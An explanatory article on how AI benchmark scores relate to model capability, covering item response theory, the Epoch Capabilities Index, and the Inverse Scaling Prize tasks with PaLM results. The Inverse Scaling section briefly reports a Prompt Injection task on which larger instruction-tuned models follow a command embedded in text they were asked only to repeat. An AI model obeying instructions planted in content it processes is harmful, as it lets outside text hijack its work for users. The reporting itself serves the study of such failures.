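# Do AI benchmark scores track capability, and can they move against it?

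## What a benchmark score is and what it would mean for it to track capability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. Most current benchmarks test language models, which learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text and which developers then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and connects them with two turning points in the field. In 1987, a speech benchmark from the US military's research agency showed that advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods, and funding dried up for years. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and the present boom began.

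Scores now matter outside research too. Developers advertise new models with them, and the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). Both uses assume that a higher score means a more capable model. That is usually a fair assumption, because scores on most benchmarks rise together as models improve. On some tasks, though, the better model gets the lower score, and interpreting that result requires defining "better" as carefully as "score".

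### From answers to a score

GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, contains an item about a relay team. Aaron runs each mile twice as fast as Vanessa, but Vanessa runs twice as far. Vanessa ran 4 miles and Aaron ran for 16 minutes, and the model must work out how many minutes Vanessa ran. The answer key, which *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) reprints, gives 64. A program finds the final answer in the model's response, compares it with the key, and records 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average of these values, so a model that matches the key on 900 items out of 1,000 scores 90%.

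Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and described each as a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the word problems, and the metric is exact match with the answer key. Exact matching is the most common rule, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used it for at least part of their scoring. Some give partial credit (20.9%), some have a language model judge the answers (17.1%), and some ask people to rate them (13.0%). Programming benchmarks often run the model's code to test whether it behaves correctly, instead of comparing it with an answer key.

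Someone chose each of these parts, and a different choice could have given the same model a different score. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required a particular output format, so a model may work out the right answer but lose the mark for formatting it wrongly.

A score also depends on which questions the benchmark includes. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the share of the benchmark's questions that a model gets right, from generalized accuracy, the share it would get right across the larger population of similar questions. People usually want to know generalized accuracy, which is less certain. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a rival that scores 83% may well be no better on similar questions.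 Some apparent reversals between two models will therefore be noise. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

### Capability as a hidden quantity

Capability is what a model can do across a range of tasks, and nobody observes it directly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics and don't really care how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and personality. They see answers to test questions and infer a hidden, or latent, trait behind them.

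Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write the relation as a sum:

score = latent quality + systematic bias + noise

Latent quality is the model's true level. Bias is any predictable gap between that level and performance on the benchmark, and noise is random error. Adding more items of the same kind averages out the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. If the bias differs between models, it can reverse their ranking. For example, a model with a true quality of 70 and a bias of +8 scores 78, while a better model with a true quality of 75 and no bias scores 75.

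### Which kind of improvement?

A claim that scores fall "as models improve" is incomplete until it names the measure of improvement. At least five are in use.

The oldest measure is size, meaning the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside a neural network that training sets. A related measure is training computation, the total amount of arithmetic done in training, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Kearns describes the neural scaling laws that made these two measures prominent. When developers increase parameters, data and computation in the right proportions, models get smoothly better at predicting text, along a power-law curve. The original laws concern text prediction, so using them to predict a score on a given benchmark takes a further step.

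Release date is a third measure, but a loose one, because it reflects everything developers have learned in the meantime. The fourth is a capability index, a single number for each model estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes a well-known one, and its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that the method works because benchmark scores correlate highly even across different subjects. Unlike the other measures, an index is made up of benchmark scores, so a benchmark that moves against it is moving against other benchmarks.

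Finally, a model can reason for longer. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can allow more or fewer of them. This changes only the effort per question, not the model itself. According to Epoch AI, experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best, meaning that each doubling of effort brings roughly the same gain.

A score can rise along one of these measures and fall along another. Suppose a developer releases a large model and, a year later, a small one that scores lower on some benchmark. Across the two models, the score falls with release date but rises with parameter count. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" when a score falls as a stated measure of improvement, usually model size, increases.

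The measures can also be hard to separate. Kearns analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of scores, and found that a standard statistical method for extracting capabilities from them produced one dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. A plot of scores against "capability" may therefore largely be a plot of scores against parameter count.

### The item response model

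Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests of human abilities, have a formula for the relation between a test-taker's ability and success on a single item. They call it an item response model, and its basic form is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty lie on the same scale, whose zero point is arbitrary. The item's discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success changes with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, whatever the value of a. The slope of the curve at that point is a/4, according to the textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory*.

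Take an item of difficulty 0 and a model of ability 2. With a = 1, exp(−2) is 0.135, and the chance of success is 1/1.135, or 0.88. With a = −1 the exponent changes sign, exp(2) is 7.39, and the chance drops to 1/8.39, or 0.12. The same calculation for five levels of ability gives:

| Ability | a = 1 | a = 0 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
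| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

When a = 1, more able models do better on the item. When a = 0, the item carries no information about ability. When a is negative, as with a = −1, every gain in ability lowers the chance of success, so the score moves against capability.

A benchmark score is an average over items, and success can rise with ability on some items and fall on others. Suppose a benchmark has ten items of difficulty 0, nine with a = 1 and one with a = −1. A model of ability −1 should score about 32% and a model of ability 1 about 68%, so the score tracks ability even though success on one item falls as ability rises. With five items of each kind, every model should score 50%. A score can also stop tracking capability because the items are too easy. On an item with a = 1, a model five units above the difficulty already succeeds more than 99% of the time, so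 a stronger model can barely improve. Researchers call a benchmark made up of such items saturated. Saturation flattens the score but doesn't make it fall as capability rises.

*The Basics of Item Response Theory* treats a negative discrimination parameter, a, on the correct answer as a warning that either the item is poorly written or some piece of misinformation is common among high-ability students. The relay question complicates that advice because its answer key is right, even though it has the lowest discrimination of any GSM8K item in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, at −0.264. Aaron ran 2 miles in 16 minutes, or 8 minutes a mile, while Vanessa needs 16 minutes a mile, so her 4 miles take 64 minutes. A negative value describes the pattern of responses, and finding its cause requires examining the item and the answers given to it.

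Analysts seldom know test-takers' abilities in advance, so they estimate abilities and item values together from which items each test-taker answered correctly. A negative *a* then means that test-takers who do well on most of the other items are less likely to get this one right. If most of the items measure the wrong thing, so does the ability scale. The textbook states that difficulty and discrimination describe only the shape of an item's curve, and that whether the item measures the intended ability is a separate question.

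Researchers now fit these models to AI systems, with some adjustments. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treats language models as the test-takers and safe responses as correct answers, and finds that discrimination, *a*, varies by roughly a factor of ten within each of eight benchmarks. Its fitting method assumes that *a* follows a log-normal distribution, which allows only positive values. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, also keep *a* positive in their analysis of 114 models. They add a floor, for lucky guesses, and a ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. An item on which stronger models do worse then has a ceiling below its floor. A study may therefore report no negative values of *a* because its method ruled them out beforehand.

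### Comparing two orderings

Equal gains in ability do not produce equal gains in score. On the item with a = 1 in the table, going from ability 0 to 1 raises the chance of success by 23 percentage points, but going from 2 to 3 raises it by only 7. The forum post *General capability* argues that if benchmark data can show only that one model is better than another, and not by how much, they cannot show how fast AI is progressing. Many comparisons between a benchmark and a capability measure use ranks because ranks require only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them.

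The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, or rho. It runs from 1, when two orderings are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, rho can be calculated from the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. For five models, it is 1 minus one-twentieth of that sum.

Suppose a capability index ranks five models A, B, C, D, E from best to worst. If a benchmark ranks them A, C, B, D, E, two models are off by one place each, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and Spearman's rho is 0.9. If the benchmark reverses the whole order, the differences are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, their squares sum to 40 and rho is −1. If A instead falls from first place to last and the others each move up one, the squares sum to 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20 and rho is 0, although the other four models are still in the right order relative to each other. One misplaced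 model can therefore produce a low rho. When there are few models, a high rho can also occur by chance, since 5 of the 120 possible orders of five models give a rho of 0.9 or more.

### How scores and capability can come apart

A proxy measure stands in for a quantity that matters but is harder to measure. Every benchmark is a proxy in this broad sense, since it measures agreement with an answer key in place of a skill. The score can mislead when a model can improve at the skill while its score falls, or get worse at it while its score rises.

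Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score on the benchmark would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. A model can then repeat an answer from memory, which makes its score overstate its skill. One defence is to keep the items secret. NIST does this in a testing programme it announced in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, 2026).

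Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart put forward the idea in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. In AI, the slang term "benchmaxxing" refers to developers prioritising high benchmark scores while their models lag in the capabilities those scores are meant to measure.

When a better model scores worse, there are four explanations to test, and each suggests its own check:

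- The score measures a proxy. If so, a more direct measure of the same skill should rise where the score falls.
- Aggregation or the scoring rule hides or creates the trend. Averages can do this, most strikingly in Simpson's paradox, where a trend that holds within every group reverses when someone pools the groups. Rescoring or regrouping the same answers should then change the picture.
- The answer key is wrong. On a two-choice item the curve for the wrong option is the mirror image of the curve for the right one, so a key that marks the wrong option turns a positive a into a negative one. Correcting the key should turn it back.
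- The test conditions hold the model back. These include the instructions, the limit on answer length and the scaffold, which is the software that surrounds the model during a test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that benchmark results from outside sources generally do not use the same scaffold for different models. Running the same model again under other conditions should then recover the missing marks.

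## The Epoch Capabilities Index: how far benchmarks agree

The best evidence that benchmark scores track something in common is that one number per model predicts most of them fairly well. Epoch AI publishes such numbers as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a late 2025 paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method, which was designed to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Many models have no benchmark in common because benchmarks saturate quickly and evaluators move on to harder ones.

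Raw scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly because benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder mathematics problems. If two equally capable models each took only one of these tests, the one that took the mock AIME would look far better.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

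The method gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It relates them by:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

This is the item response model with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. It uses the same curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and the slope corresponds to an item's discrimination. A benchmark with a shallow slope has tasks that vary widely in difficulty, so it can separate models over a wider range of capability.

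Take two invented benchmarks, Easy and Hard, and three models. Easy sets the scale, with difficulty 0 and slope 1.

| Model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 6 |

We can work out the last column using the inverse of σ, the log-odds ln(score / (1 − score)), which turns 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% into roughly −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. On Easy, the log-odds equal the capabilities, so A is at 0 and B is at 2. From A to B, capability rises by 2 but the log-odds on Hard rise by only 1, so Hard has a slope of 0.5. B's log-odds of −1 on Hard must equal 0.5 × (2 − difficulty), so Hard's difficulty is 4. C's log-odds of 1 on Hard must equal 0.5 × (capability − 4), so C's capability is 6. The formula predicts that C, which was not tested on Easy, would score 99.8% on it.

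Suppose C then takes Easy and scores 60%. That score implies a capability of 0.4, while its score on Hard implies 6, and no single capability fits both. Real data contain many milder conflicts. The researchers used a computer to search for the values that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The gaps that remain, called residuals, show where benchmarks disagree.

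The scores alone don't determine the scale. Predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This also set the scale's direction, since flipping every sign would fit the scores equally well. "More capable" means the direction in which WinoGrande scores rise, and a benchmark whose scores fell in that direction would need a negative slope.

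The published index uses an easier-to-read scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results per model, according to Epoch AI. It now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version of the fit, whose estimates reflect the uncertainty in the data.

The original analysis used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions had an average R² (the share of variation in scores they account for) of 0.81. With the threshold lowered to 25 scores, the average was 0.71. These are good results for one number per model, though the method also fitted two parameters per benchmark.

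Developers may train towards the benchmarks they advertise. To test this, the researchers compared nine benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with ten on which they had not, all from 2024 or later. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave gaps as large, so the comparison doesn't establish that developers were gaming the tests, but it included too few benchmarks to rule that out.

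A more important limitation here is that the index uses only each model's average score on each benchmark, so a benchmark can fit the curve well even if stronger models do worse on some of its items.

### How closely benchmarks agree

A more direct check is to compare how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. Epoch AI calculated Spearman correlations for a group of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If the benchmarks mainly measured separate skills, the correlation between categories should be much lower than the correlation within them.

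Correlations between the index and individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. High correlations are expected because the index is calculated from these benchmarks. Even the lowest correlation was clearly positive, so none of these benchmarks moved against the index overall.

How much the 0.73 proves depends on which models are compared. As Epoch AI points out, one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. A range this wide can produce a high correlation by itself. If two benchmarks rank five old models and five new ones, and both place every new model above every old one, the expected correlation is 0.76 even when their orderings within each group are unrelated. If the second benchmark exactly reversed the first one's order within each group, the correlation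 would still be 0.52.

Epoch AI's data don't divide cleanly into two generations, so this doesn't fully explain its result. But with a correlation of 0.73, benchmarks can still rank models of the same generation quite differently, and those are the models people usually choose between.

The index also predicts time horizons, which are not among its inputs. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon as the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of METR's models and tested it on the rest, where the R² was 0.85. The median R² was 0.62 for the eighteen single benchmarks with enough data for the same test. Combining benchmarks evidently helps, although time horizons and benchmark scores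 have both risen steeply over time, and any two measures that do so will correlate.

### One large dimension and a small one

Even if one number predicts scores well, the residuals may contain a pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for one with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores, called a component, that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

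The first component accounted for about half the variance. The dozen benchmarks that make up most of it had weights ranging from 0.19, for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, to 0.30, for the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. These weights are all positive and similar in size, so a model scores high on this component by doing well at nearly everything, including science, coding, mathematics and games. We would expect this pattern if the benchmarks share a general capability.

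The second component is much smaller, and its weights have mixed signs:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | workplace tasks | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building a factory in a game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | understanding video | −0.35 |
| Visual Physics Comprehension Test | physics from pictures | −0.28 |
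| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

A model scores high on "Claudiness" if it is good at acting as an agent but poor at vision and advanced mathematics for its general level. The name comes from the five highest-scoring models, which were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom.

Epoch AI calls this component borderline significant because it was only about as large as the second component that random data of the same shape would produce. The analysis also filled gaps in the table of scores with estimates from similar cases, which probably made the data look tidier than they are. Still, the index's residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than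 predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Two models with the same index score can therefore be good at different work.

Epoch AI offers two interpretations of the large component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but customers want all of them, so developers raise them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds unless a developer neglected an ability, which would still improve in the deep world but lag in the contingent one. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI counts as weak evidence for the contingent world.

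In the deep world, a high index suggests that a model will be competent even at tasks no developer has thought of, while in the contingent world it suggests competence only at the kinds of task developers work on.

### A second scale from the same scores

An index could also reflect its builders' choices. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a separate capability scale to study how fast AI prices are falling. It covers 782 models and 64 benchmarks, and its statistical model and method of linking old benchmarks to new ones both differ from the ECI's. Across the 504 models on both scales, its rank correlation with the ECI is 0.93.

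Zhu's scale is not fully independent of the index, because Zhu took the scores from Epoch AI's own database. Their agreement shows that the ranking holds under a different method, but not that it would hold with different scores. Ranking models by release date alone would agree with Zhu's scale nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.88. Zhu concedes that almost any competent measure of capability would pass such checks.

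Agreement with LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers, was weaker, at 0.70 across 69 models. People's votes and benchmark scores favour many of the same models, but the two measures are far from interchangeable.

### Is the common factor just model size?

Larger models do better at most things, but size explains only part of the shared dimension. Kearns compared 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles in logic, language and common sense. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns removed the part of each subtask's scores that parameter count predicted. Models of similar size therefore still tend to do well or badly on many subtasks at once, perhaps because they differ in training data or general training effort.

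Kearns then fitted five hidden factors to the scores. The dominant factor, which appears to be a proxy for model size, accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. Parameter count predicted this factor with an R² of 0.47. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor in data from the same OpenLLM Leaderboard and named it "Artificial General Ability", an interpretation that Kearns rejects.

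Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, treats parameter count as an input that raises each hidden capability, and links capabilities to scores by a logistic curve instead of a straight line. With these changes, three smaller factors replace the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first covers simple counting and parsing. The second covers reasoning and meaning, such as sarcasm, and the third covers problems that require keeping track of many steps, which mostly only the largest models can solve.

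Accounting for size may not be what broke up the dominant factor. Kearns also fitted a version with the logistic curve but no parameter count, and the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The straight-line assumption seems to have created much of the dominance. A factor that resembles size can also be real. Reading and arithmetic scores both rise with age across a school because older pupils are better at both. Similarly, if extra parameters make models better at many things, a real general ability will correlate with parameter count.

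Prediction is a fairer test. Kearns estimated capabilities from 18 subtasks, learned how they related to the nineteenth from the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the top 20%. After repeating this for every subtask, the mean squared errors, on a transformed score scale, were:

| Method | Average error on unseen scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Capabilities from principal components | 1.473 |
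| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

The gap between the first two methods is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask, Temporal sequences. Both capability methods beat the third method, parameter count, on all 19 subtasks, so results on other tasks contain information about performance on a new task that model size does not. However, all 19 are multiple-choice puzzles from one collection, so this is a modest test of whether the result holds for other kinds of tasks.

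### Do the units mean anything?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. Critics object that the scores can't establish that the steps are equal.

If three models have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2, taking the exponential of each gives 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The order is the same, but the second gap is now 2.7 times the first. Each benchmark's curve can be redrawn on this stretched scale so that it gives every model exactly the same score as before. The only reason to prefer the original scale is that its curves are logistic, an assumption that the data do little to support over the alternatives. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the overall R² was 0.868, compared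 with 0.864 for the logistic version.

On the original scale, the step from Claude 2.0 to GPT-4o (1.40 to 1.77) is the same size as the step from o1 to GPT-5 (2.28 to 2.65). The paper's formula for converting capability into time horizon is exponential, so on the time-horizon scale the second step is about 26 times as large as the first. Both scales put the four models in the same order. Neither set of scores is enough to determine whether progress between these models' releases was steady or explosive.

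The same problem affects claims that progress has sped up. The paper finds that frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Spacing the scale differently could shrink or enlarge that change. The detection method also produces false alarms, reporting an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

Zhu ran into the difficulty when measuring how fast the price of a given level of capability falls, which requires knowing how far apart models are, not just which is better. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on Zhu's scale behaved differently for models released in different years, a pattern consistent with contamination. Refitting the scale without those six barely changed the ranking of 496 models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But the estimated annual price decline shrank from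 59% to 32% when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact. Under the paper's main method, which allows for error in those estimates, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some conclusions from the index still hold however its scale is stretched. Stretching never changes the order of models, so "GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4" does not depend on the units. Some comparisons of gaps also hold. If four models rank A, B, C, D, the gap from A to D exceeds the gap from B to C on any scale that keeps the order. Time lags don't change either, because the number of months one developer took to match another's earlier model depends only on release dates and on which model ranks higher.

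However, the order of the models depends on the mix of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight, and adding a few coding benchmarks would presumably raise Claude models relative to their rivals. The mix matters mainly when comparing models with nearly equal scores, rather than models released years apart.

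A general ranking can also be a poor guide to a particular skill. For five benchmarks with question-by-question records, Zhu estimated each model's ability from that benchmark's questions alone and compared the result with the general scale. The median rank correlation was 0.73. For chess puzzles the correlation was 0.10, so a model's general capability was almost no help in predicting how it would rank on them.

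## The Inverse Scaling Prize: tasks on which larger language models did worse

In the early 2020s researchers found tasks on which larger language models scored lower than smaller ones.

### TruthfulQA and its reversal

The best-known early case is TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. Its questions are ones that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. One asks what to take for a viral infection. The right option is rest and fluids, and a wrong one is a full course of antibiotics. Larger models gave fewer correct answers than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, call this unwanted imitation. Some training text repeats misconceptions, so a model that predicts that text better may repeat them more often.

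Two years later the trend had reversed, and more capable models tended to score higher on TruthfulQA. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether benchmarks presented as tests of AI safety were measuring general capability. It gave 26 chat models capability scores using the first principal component of their results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which Epoch AI also used in its search for "Claudiness". Models' scores on a version of TruthfulQA with one true option per question had a rank correlation of 0.81 with these capability scores and 0.83 with training computation. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. These figures aren't quite comparable, because a benchmark usually correlates more closely with a composite than with another single benchmark, but TruthfulQA clearly behaved like a test of general capability.

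The reversal has several possible causes, because the models of 2024 differed from the earlier ones in more than size. Developers train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, and McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which such training reversed the trend on misconceptions. A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a forum post about the study by adamk, Ren and colleagues, objected that more capable models tend to be newer and to have had more safety work, which could produce the correlation by itself. But chat training can't be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.70 among 27 base models, which have not had that training. According to the post, TruthfulQA had looked less correlated with scale among weaker models, so the direction of a trend may depend on the range of models compared.

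### The contest and its eleven winners

To collect more tasks of this kind, McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest in 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize, with a prize pool of $250,000. Each entry had to include at least 300 items, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of scores from GPT-3 models of several sizes. The organisers then ran the entries on other models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, to check that any decline was not specific to GPT-3. Training the smallest models took about 10^18 arithmetic operations, and training the largest took more than 10^23.

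Ten of the eleven winning tasks are multiple choice, usually with two options, in which case random guessing scores 50%. A program takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The eleventh task, Prompt Injection, uses loss, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct text, so lower loss is better.

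The organisers guarded against two causes of a false decline. The first is a wrong answer key. To check for this, contractors answered at least 50 items from each winning task, and their answers matched the key on 98% to 100% of them. The second is a score based on the gap between two results. For example, larger versions of Codex, a model for writing code, wrote more correct programs whether or not the code they had to continue contained subtle bugs. But they improved faster on the clean code, so a benchmark that scored the growing gap would have shown a decline. The contest allowed such measures only with a strong justification, and no winning task used one.

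The contest drew 99 entries. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each, and the organisers awarded no second or grand prize, because no entry made a compelling case that the failure would have serious consequences in real use. They sorted the winners by four proposed causes:

| Proposed cause | Task | What the model should do | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, typo included | Corrects the typo |
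| Strong prior | Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | "fonder" |
| Strong prior | Redefine | Treat π as 462 and give its first digit | 3 |
| Strong prior | Prompt Injection | Repeat or capitalise a sentence that contains a command | Follows the command |
| Unwanted imitation | Modus Tollens | Accept the argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Rejects it |
| Distractor task | Pattern Match Suppression | End an alternating sequence unexpectedly | Continues the pattern |
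| Distractor task | NeQA | Say what a beagle is not | Says what a beagle is |
| Distractor task | Sig Figs | Round to 2 significant figures | Rounds to 2 decimal places |
| Distractor task | Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that would help to answer a question | Chooses a fact already given |
| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judges it by its result |
| Misleading examples | Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after a run of solved ones | Copies the latest answer |

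A strong prior is a habit learned in training that outweighs the instructions in the prompt. A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the intended one. Misleading examples are solved examples in the prompt that are correct but also fit a wrong rule.

In two of the strong-prior tasks, training models to follow instructions seems to have worsened performance. On Resisting Correction, the decline was steeper in two families of models with such training. On Prompt Injection, loss fell as training compute increased to about 10^21 operations, then rose. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smallest models could not copy the sentence, somewhat larger ones could, and still larger ones began to obey the command inside it. If so, getting better at following instructions lowered models' scores on a task that required ignoring some of them.

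### A Hindsight Neglect item

Each Hindsight Neglect prompt asks whether a player was right to take a bet, after ten solved examples of the same question. The answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is the average result over many plays. In one item, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The expected value is 0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70, so the correct answer is no. Playing was a bad decision even though he happened to win.

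Here is that question beside two of the solved examples that come before it:

| Bet | Expected value | Result | Was the expected value positive? | Did the player win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 91% chance of losing $900, 9% of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No | No |
| Example: 30% chance of losing $5, 70% of winning $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes | Yes |
| Question: 94% chance of losing $50, 6% of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No | Yes |

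In all ten examples, the players with good bets won and the players with bad bets lost, so the rule "a decision was right if the player won" gives the correct answer every time without any arithmetic. In every item of the task, this rule gives the wrong answer only on the final question. A model that has picked up the rule and applies it without error therefore scores 0%. A model too weak to pick up any rule guesses and scores about 50%, so the less capable model gets the higher score.

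### Larger models and the U-shape

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the winning tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The organisers had not yet published their full results. Training the largest PaLM model took about five times as much computation as training any model in the contest. Larger models still did steadily worse on only four of the eleven tasks. Performance on six fell and then rose, a pattern called U-shaped scaling, and on one it rose throughout. The table gives percentages of correct answers, except for Prompt Injection, where the figures are losses. The last two columns give the largest model's results with one extra solved example in the prompt, and with a solved example that also spells out the reasoning.

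| Task | Trend | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B, extra example | 540B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Match Suppression | Declines | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 52 |
| Into the Unknown | Declines | 50 | 50 | 36 | 37 | 48 | 83 |
| Redefine | Declines | 72 | 65 | 57 | 44 | 69 | 71 |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | Declines | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 | not tested |
| NeQA | U-shaped | 44 | 46 | 29 | 40 | 53 | 89 |
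| Memo Trap | U-shaped | 55 | 34 | 31 | 40 | 58 | 83 |
| Modus Tollens | U-shaped | 100 | 0 | 58 | 76 | 51 | 100 |
| Sig Figs | U-shaped | 41 | 38 | 27 | 60 | 74 | 33 |
| Hindsight Neglect | U-shaped | 47 | 20 | 45 | 88 | 84 | 97 |
| Resisting Correction | U-shaped | 93 | 73 | 77 | 83 | 98 | 98 |
| Repetitive Algebra | Rises | 22 | 40 | 45 | 91 | 90 | 65 |

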